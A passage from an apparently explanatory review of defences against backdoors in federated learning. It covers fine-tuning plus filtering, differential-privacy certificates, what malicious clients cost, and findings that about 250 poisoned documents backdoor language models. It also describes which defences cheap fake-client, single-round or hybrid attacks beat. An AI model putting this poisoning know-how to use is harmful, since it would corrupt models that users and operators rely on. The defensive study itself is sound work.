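The server could keep every model on the list instead of choosing one, and answer only when they all agree. If at least one model is clean, any unanimous answer matches that model's answer, whatever the trigger. Attackers could still make the system refuse to answer. This approach would not need an honest majority, but it would need a minimum share of honest clients, and nobody has a list-decoding method for neural networks that guarantees a clean model on the list.

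### Proofs that clients trained correctly

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, are another substitute for trust in the clients. They can enforce the limits on update size that Fenaux and colleagues mention, and could in principle also show that a client ran the prescribed training algorithm on some dataset. That would rule out model poisoning and leave attackers with data poisoning, which needed many times more clients in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments.

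No such proof can show that the labels are right. In the two-worlds argument, every client follows the protocol, so every client's proof would be valid in both worlds.

### Filtering large deviations and fine-tuning away small ones

The server can also fine-tune the finished model by training it further on the clean, trusted data. This can erase a weakly planted backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux et al.) combines fine-tuning with a filter that catches strongly planted ones.

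They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious update:

$$\delta=\Big\|\,\mathbb E\big[\bar u_{\text{honest}}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}\big]\Big\|_2 .$$

If the average honest update is (1, 0) and the average malicious one is (1, 3), then $\delta$ is 3.

1. The larger $\delta$ is, the more malicious updates stand out. A filter or robust aggregation rule should therefore stop every attack above some threshold $\delta_1$. This part of the defence is the anvil.
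2. The smaller $\delta$ is, the closer the trained model is to a clean one. Fine-tuning should therefore remove every backdoor below some threshold $\delta_2$. This part is the hammer.
3. An attack can survive both only if its deviation lies between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$.

Their Conjecture 1 is that some pair of defences has $\delta_2\ge\delta_1$, which would leave no gap. Suppose a filter stops every attack with a deviation above 5. An attack with a deviation of 4 gets through if fine-tuning removes only those below 3, but no attack gets through if fine-tuning removes all those below 6.

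The hammer in their experiments is a variant of super-fine-tuning, an existing method that works on centrally trained models but failed in federated learning. The variant adds a limit on the size of each gradient and trains for 100 passes over the clean data.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images split evenly among 20 clients who all took part in every round. The server had 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the total. The attacker controlled 1, 2, 4 or 8 clients and saw the defence's settings and every honest update in advance. Its goal was to make the model assign one chosen class to images containing a fixed pattern. The defence counted as broken if the attack success rate exceeded 50%.

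They tested fine-tuning alone and in combination with six other defenses. Two of these, Krum and norm bounding, appeared earlier; norm bounding limits the length of updates. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise. Multi-Metrics scores each update on three measures of distance and keeps the 30% with the lowest scores. Median of means averages the updates within random groups of clients and takes the median of those averages. The repeated version does this ten times.

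| Partner for fine-tuning | Malicious clients that broke the partner alone | Malicious clients that broke the pair | Attack success against the pair | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 68% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |
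| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 | 94% | 81% |
| None (fine-tuning alone) | – | 1 | 87% | 79% |

The last two columns give the smallest number of malicious clients that broke the pair, or 8 if none did. A single client broke Krum, norm bounding and fine-tuning when each worked alone, but Krum and fine-tuning together held against eight. This is good evidence that the two kinds of defence cover different attacks. Combining one of each isn't enough, though, because fine-tuning did not raise the number of malicious clients needed to break either version of median of means.

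The three successful pairs also worked in other settings. When clients' data differed, attack success was 13 to 38%, and accuracy fell to 70 to 74%. On handwritten digits, attack success was 12 to 37%, with accuracy near 98%. Fine-tuning on more than 4% of the data brought almost no further benefit.

### How far Hammer and Anvil supports its conjecture

Fenaux and colleagues call their claims propositions but support them with observations rather than proofs. The claim about fine-tuning is the most doubtful. It assumes that a model with weights close to clean ones is nearly clean, yet Wang and colleagues proved that backdoored weights can be very close to clean ones. Two attacks with the same deviation may also differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, because $\delta$ measures only distance, not what the update does.

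This affects the experiments as well as the theory. The attacks on the pairs rely on another proposition, that the best attack against the filter is also the best attack against the filter and fine-tuning together, which holds if survival depends only on $\delta$. If it doesn't, a stronger attack may exist that nobody has tried. An earlier version of the paper reports, though, that Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive super-fine-tuning in centrally trained models, failed against the new variant.

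The conjecture needs a condition on accuracy. As written, a fine-tuning step that wiped the model would satisfy it, because wiping the model removes every backdoor, whatever its deviation. The three pairs that closed the gap were about 3 to 10 percentage points less accurate than an undefended model under attack.

The three successful pairs pass the 50% test, but they don't meet the stricter standard of matching a clean model, because they weaken the backdoor without removing it. Fenaux and colleagues ran four older attacks against these pairs, with eight malicious clients each time. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the attack success rate was only 3 to 4%, so a clean model's rate is probably no higher. Against the attacker with full information, the rate was at least three times as high.

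The adaptive attacks used a fixed pattern as the trigger. An edge-case backdoor could be harder for both halves of the defence to handle, because honest clients with rare data also look like outliers, and 2,000 clean images may include no example of the rare input.

Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't give a guarantee at every attacker fraction. The argument for the filter assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and the experiments stopped at 8 malicious clients out of 20 because Krum's guarantee ends there. With 11 malicious clients, a filter could flag the honest updates as outliers. The server would then have to rely on fine-tuning, which had already failed against a single malicious client.

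## Why do defenders aim to raise the attacker's cost?

No known method removes every backdoor from a realistic model at every attacker fraction, so many defenders try to increase the resources an attacker needs to plant one. A long password protects an account in the same way. Anyone could guess it eventually, but that would take more guesses than most attackers can make.

Researchers measure an attacker's cost in several units:

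- the number of clients it controls
- the number of malicious updates those clients send, which depends on how many rounds they take part in
- the money it takes to obtain each client
- the knowledge it needs, such as the aggregation rule or data that resemble those of honest clients
- how soon the backdoor fades once the attack stops, since the attacker has to keep renewing one that fades.

These units can rank attacks differently. Suppose a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds. Each client takes part about 20 times, so four malicious clients send about 80 malicious updates. One malicious client that was picked in every round would send 200.

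Researchers mostly support raising the attacker's cost implicitly, through what they choose to measure. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) come closest to stating it as an aim in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, where they count a defence as more robust when it "requires more attackers to achieve the same effect of the attack". In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier research for ignoring "the difficulty and cost of at-scale compromises" and argue that a defence for a real system should be judged against attackers who could plausibly exist. Fenaux and colleagues instead design for an attacker with full information, because a defence that stops this attacker also stops weaker ones. Their result still only raises the number of clients an attacker needs, since it covers up to 8 malicious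 clients out of 20.

### Limiting what one client can change

The strongest formal version of this approach comes from privacy research. A training method is differentially private if changing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any resulting model. This hides what the person contributed and limits their influence on the model, whether they are honest or malicious.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this property to limit data poisoning in centrally trained models. Xie and colleagues, whose lead author also led the work on CRFL, extended it to federated learning. Their version is user-level, so it limits the influence of a whole client, including all its data and every update it sends. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of clients that differ in one client, and let $M$ be the training method. For every set $E$ of possible models,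 user-level differential privacy requires

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is zero, one client can make any outcome at most 65% more likely, because $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65. A small $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions, and privacy with $\delta=0$ is called pure.

To achieve this, the server shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, adds up the updates, adds random noise to the sum and divides by the number of clients in the round. Every round adds to $\epsilon$, so the final value covers all the rounds that a client took part in. The guarantee holds whatever a malicious client sends, whereas CRFL's certificate assumes a prescribed attack. It does depend on a trusted server to apply the limit and add the noise. With secure aggregation, clients would have to prove that their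 updates are within the limit.

### How many malicious clients a prediction survives

Training is random, so Xie and colleagues use the average score that each label receives over many training runs. Let $F_A$ be the winning label's average score when all clients are honest, and let $F_B$ be the runner-up's. With pure privacy, the certificate takes three steps.

1. Replacing one honest client with a malicious one can lower or raise any average score by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$.
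2. Replacing $k$ clients one after another can change it by a factor of at most $e^{k\epsilon}$.
3. In the worst case the winner falls to $e^{-k\epsilon}F_A$ and the runner-up rises to $e^{k\epsilon}F_B$. The prediction can't change while the first is larger than the second, which means while

$$k<K=\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

Suppose the winner's score is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.05, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. Then $K$ is $\ln 18$, or 2.89, and the certificate covers two malicious clients. With two, the winner's score is at least 0.33 and the runner-up's is at most 0.14. With three, the limits are 0.20 and 0.22, so these bounds no longer rule out a change in the winner.

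The published formula is slightly conservative. All the scores add up to 1, so in this example the labels other than the winner share 0.1. Three malicious clients can raise that total to at most 0.45, which leaves the winner with at least 0.55. Three malicious clients therefore can't change the prediction, although the formula certifies it against only two.

When $\delta$ isn't zero, the certified number becomes

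$$K=\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\epsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\epsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

### What remains of the attacker's loss

The second certificate limits how well an attack can work. Let $J(D)$ be the trained model's average loss on the attacker's own goal, for instance on triggered images that carry the attacker's label. The attacker wants this loss to be low. Ma and colleagues call it the attack cost, but it measures how far the attacker falls short of the goal, not what the attacker spends.

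An average is built up from the probabilities of individual outcomes, and privacy limits how much each of these can change. One malicious participant can therefore reduce a loss that is never negative by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. Applying this $k$ times gives

$$J(D')\ge e^{-k\epsilon}J(D).$$

Suppose the loss is the usual one for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the attacker's label. A clean loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 14%. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound guarantees a loss of at least 0.74 against two malicious clients, which corresponds to 48%. Against five, it guarantees only 0.16, which corresponds to 85%, so it offers little protection.

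Turned around, the same inequality gives a minimum number of clients. To divide the loss by $\tau$, the attacker needs at least

$$k\ge\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\tau .$$

At $\epsilon=0.5$, an attacker needs at least five clients for a tenfold reduction and at least ten for a hundredfold reduction. Halving $\epsilon$ roughly doubles both numbers. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, attacks on private learners worked once the attacker could change enough examples, but they did less damage than the theory allows. Either the real protection is stronger than the bound guarantees, or better attacks exist.

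Pure privacy also limits the chance that a backdoor works. If a trigger has a 1% chance of working on a model trained by honest clients, $k$ malicious clients can raise this to at most $e^{k\epsilon}$ times 1%. At $\epsilon=0.5$ that is 2.7% for two clients and 12% for five. For ten it is 148%, which is no limit because it exceeds 100%. This bound has the form of a certificate of removal, because it compares the model with a clean one, and it formally holds for any number of malicious clients. But it grows so fast with $k$ that in practice it is useful only against a few.

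### The price in accuracy

More noise always strengthens the bound on the attacker's loss, but it can weaken the certificate for predictions. Adding enough noise to halve $\epsilon$ to 0.25 would raise $K$ from 2.89 to 5.78 if the scores stayed at 0.9 and 0.05. If the extra noise lowered the model's confidence and the scores became 0.6 and 0.35, $K$ would be 1.08, enough to certify against only one malicious client. On each of their three datasets, Xie and colleagues found a point beyond which more noise weakened the certificate.

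Their best result on handwritten digits used $\epsilon=0.63$. The model was 97% accurate without an attack, and the certificate covered about 4 malicious clients out of 200, or 2%. But the task was only to tell 0 from 1. With their $\delta$ of 0.0029, the formula can't certify more than 4 clients at this $\epsilon$, even if the model gives the right label a score of 1. The bound on the attacker's loss also reaches zero at ten malicious clients, whatever the clean loss.

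Harder tasks need more privacy for the best certificate. For telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, using a model pretrained on another image dataset, the certificate covered the largest number of malicious clients at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.15. It covered fewer when clients' data differed more, because the model was less accurate and its scores were closer together.

Certification also takes more computing because the certificate covers average scores. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each setting and averaged their outputs. If a deployer trains only one model, the certificate doesn't guarantee that model's prediction, because the model is a single random draw. Publishing all 1,000 models would use up to 1,000 times the privacy budget.

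Other certificates reduce accuracy too. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, a certified vote among models reached 74.2% accuracy and CRFL reached 64.1%, while plain averaging and a limit on update length both reached 86.6%.

### What a malicious client costs

A certificate gives a number of clients, and how much protection that number provides depends on what each client costs the attacker. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, distinguish compromised clients, which are real participants the attacker controls, from fake ones, which the attacker creates. An attacker can produce fake clients cheaply with software that imitates many phones on one computer, but they hold no real data.

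The prices in the paper are assumptions for connected devices such as traffic cameras. Renting a hijacked device costs $1, and one device in 100 has the application the attacker wants to target. An attacker who needs 100 compromised clients must therefore rent 10,000 devices for $10,000, whereas 100 fake clients cost $100.

The paper also introduces a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few real clients and uses their data to make the fake ones more convincing. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 when a fifth of all clients are malicious and the server takes the median of the clients' updates. The attacker aims to lower the model's overall accuracy, and random guessing would be 10% accurate.

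| Malicious clients | Assumed price | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 compromised, 247 fake | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Data from one real client helped the attacker almost as much as 200 real clients did, and cost an eightieth as much. Mozaffari and colleagues didn't test backdoors, so the savings for those attacks could be larger or smaller.

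At these prices, the best certificate on handwritten digits adds little to the attacker's cost. It covers four malicious clients, so an attacker needs at least five, which would cost $5 if fake and $500 if compromised. Doubling the certified number would roughly double the cost, but making fake clients impossible would multiply it by 100. A defender may therefore gain more from checking who can register than from a better aggregation rule.

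Large operators already make such checks, and Mozaffari and colleagues accept that nobody can add many fake clients to systems such as Google's keyboard or Apple's Siri. They consider applications built on third-party software more exposed. Federations of banks or hospitals differ from both because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

### How many clients could an attacker really control?

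In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to replace the attacker fractions common in research with realistic ones. Published attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with about a billion installations. Shejwalkar's team proposed 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which is harder because the attacker has to take over the training software.

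They called even plain averaging highly robust at these levels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% under data poisoning and to 82.9% under model poisoning. But on a handwritten character dataset, model poisoning cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, which many operators would consider a serious failure. With simple robust aggregation rules, even 1% malicious clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

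These estimates were a useful correction at the time, but the experiments measured only damage to overall accuracy. A backdoor can succeed at the same attacker fraction without reducing overall accuracy. The 8 malicious clients that planted a backdoor in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor were also about 0.01% of the total. For an app with a billion users, the same share would be 100,000 phones, but it isn't clear that a backdoor would need that many.

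### Measured costs depend on the test

If we judge an attack only by its attacker fraction, we can greatly underestimate or overestimate the resources it needs. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review with new experiments, demonstrates this for distributed backdoors, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. Earlier papers reported that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger, but they compared several attackers, each with one piece, to a single attacker with the whole trigger. The split attack therefore also had more clients and sent more malicious updates.

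Lian and colleagues separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger in 875 training runs. Going from one attacker to several, all with the complete trigger, raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally well. Placing the pieces close together gave no consistent benefit, but placing them in the four corners of the image often made the backdoor stronger and longer-lasting without requiring more clients.

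In another test, attackers sent scaled-up updates in four separate rounds. A single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of four clients that attacked once each. The number of malicious updates seems to matter more here than the number of clients sending them, so a server could make attacks harder by limiting how often each client takes part. These experiments cover only small patches on images, with plain averaging as the only baseline and five repetitions per setting.

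Dao and colleagues found in BackFed that the attack that takes the least effort also depends on the defence. They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its success rate stays above 50% after the attack stops. The table shows results for a fixed trigger pattern on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients. In the repeated attack, which ran for 300 rounds, malicious clients took part whenever the server happened to select them. In the single attack, they all took part in one round and scaled up their updates.

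| Aggregation rule | Success of repeated attack | Rounds it lasted afterwards | Success of single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 263 | 99.4% |
| Limit on update length | 48.9% | 127 | 0.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 20 | 0.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 6 | 49.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0 | 75.8% |

Krum appears very effective against the repeated attack but weak against the single one, while the reverse is true of the limit on update length. An attacker who can choose will use whichever attack takes less effort, so the cost of beating a defence is that of the easiest attack that works. The trimmed mean made the repeated attack more successful than plain averaging did, but the backdoor faded within 20 rounds, so the attacker would have to keep attacking to maintain it.

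How quickly a backdoor fades also depends on the task. Under plain averaging, the success rate of an edge-case backdoor never stayed above 50% on CIFAR-10 once the attack stopped, but on handwritten characters the backdoor lasted 198 rounds. In a next-word predictor, a backdoor planted by model replacement still had a success rate above 95% after 200 honest rounds. Of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported no rounds without an attack, so they didn't measure fading.

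Keeping the aggregation rule secret seems to add little to the attacker's cost. BackFed's attackers knew neither the rule nor the other clients' updates, yet the strongest optimised trigger reached 100% success on CIFAR-10 against six of the seven robust rules tested.

### Rare targets and single successes

An attacker needs few malicious clients to target a rare input if few honest clients have relevant data, so the number needed for common inputs would be misleading. Differential privacy partly addresses this problem because its certificate depends on how confident the clean model is, not on how many clients have seen the input. If a clean model trained on other aeroplanes gives a Southwest plane a score of 0.9 for "aeroplane" and 0.05 for "truck", an attacker needs at least three clients at $\epsilon=0.5$, even if no honest client has a photo of one. If the model is unsure, with scores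 of 0.5 and 0.4, the certificate doesn't guarantee the prediction against even one malicious client.

The protection applies equally to honest clients with unusual data. Suppose the meaning of a road sign depends on $m$ clients, so that changing all their labels would swap the scores of "stop" and "yield" from 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.05 and 0.9. The score for "yield" then rises by a factor of 18, which pure privacy allows only if $e^{m\epsilon}$ is at least 18. Substituting this into the formula for $K$ gives

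$$K\le\frac{m}{2}.$$

The certificate can't extend beyond half of the clients whose data decide the answer, because of the two-worlds limit. At $\epsilon=0.5$, it takes at least six clients to change the model's answer enough to correct a confident misreading, so three honest clients who had photographed an unfamiliar sign couldn't correct one. They couldn't under a voting certificate either.

Another objection is that an attacker may need only one success. Someone who wants a single fraudulent loan approved doesn't care whether the backdoor fades the next day. An average success rate can hide a brief success. In BackFed, a rule that adjusts the learning rate for each weight held the fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 to an average success rate of 11.3% in the last 30 rounds of the attack, but the rate peaked at 100%. If the server had released the model from that peak round, the attack would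 have worked. A server can reduce this risk by releasing models less often, and only after further training and tests, but it can't test for a trigger it doesn't know.

The attacker's chance of success also grows with repeated attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of working and the attacker can try it on 100 separately trained models, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A bound for one training run has to be much stricter if the attacker can attack many runs.

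### When the number of poisoned examples stays the same

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Many estimates instead assume that the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder on larger training sets. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

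At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

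A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them provides no evidence against the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant while the training set grows, the attack gets easier, since there are more places to insert them.

The result doesn't transfer directly to federated learning. Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, with no defence and no limit on what each document could contribute. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in one of their experiments, and they didn't test whether it would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. But 250 documents could easily fit on one client's device, so it would be unwise for a defence to rely on the percentage of poisoned data being low.

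Differential privacy can also limit the influence of individual examples. Xie and colleagues prove that their formulas still hold when $k$ counts poisoned examples instead of clients, provided the clients follow the training protocol. To stop 250 poisoned documents from reducing the attacker's loss more than tenfold, $\epsilon$ would have to be at most $\ln(10)/250$, or about 0.009. That is far stricter than the values in their client-level experiments.

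When the limits apply to whole clients, the number of malicious clients an attacker needs can grow with the system. If ten times as many clients join and ten times as many take part in each round, the server can add ten times as much noise to the sum without making the average noisier. This lowers $\epsilon$ to very roughly a tenth, so the certificate covers about ten times as many malicious clients. Xie and colleagues tested at most 805 clients, so their experiments don't show how well this works with millions.

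### When a cost bound is useful

Experiments give an upper bound on the attacker's cost, while certificates give a lower bound. An attack that succeeds with $250 worth of clients proves that the cost is at most $250, but someone may later find a cheaper attack. A certificate for four malicious clients proves that changing the prediction takes at least five. To judge whether a system is safe enough, a deployer needs the lower bound and a reliable estimate of what each client would cost.

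Both are most likely to be available in a small federation with known members. Suppose 200 clinics train a model together, a certificate holds if up to four of them are compromised, and breaking into one clinic's systems costs about $50,000. An attacker would then have to break into at least five clinics to change a certified prediction. That would cost at least $250,000, which should deter anyone who stands to gain less. The clinics would still have to accept the loss of accuracy and check that the certificate covers the predictions they care about.

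The same certificate is almost useless for an app that anyone can join with a fake account. It is also a poor basis for a decision if the attacker is a government that can afford any plausible price, or if one wrong answer could kill people. It covers only what clients do during training, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor already in the initial model.
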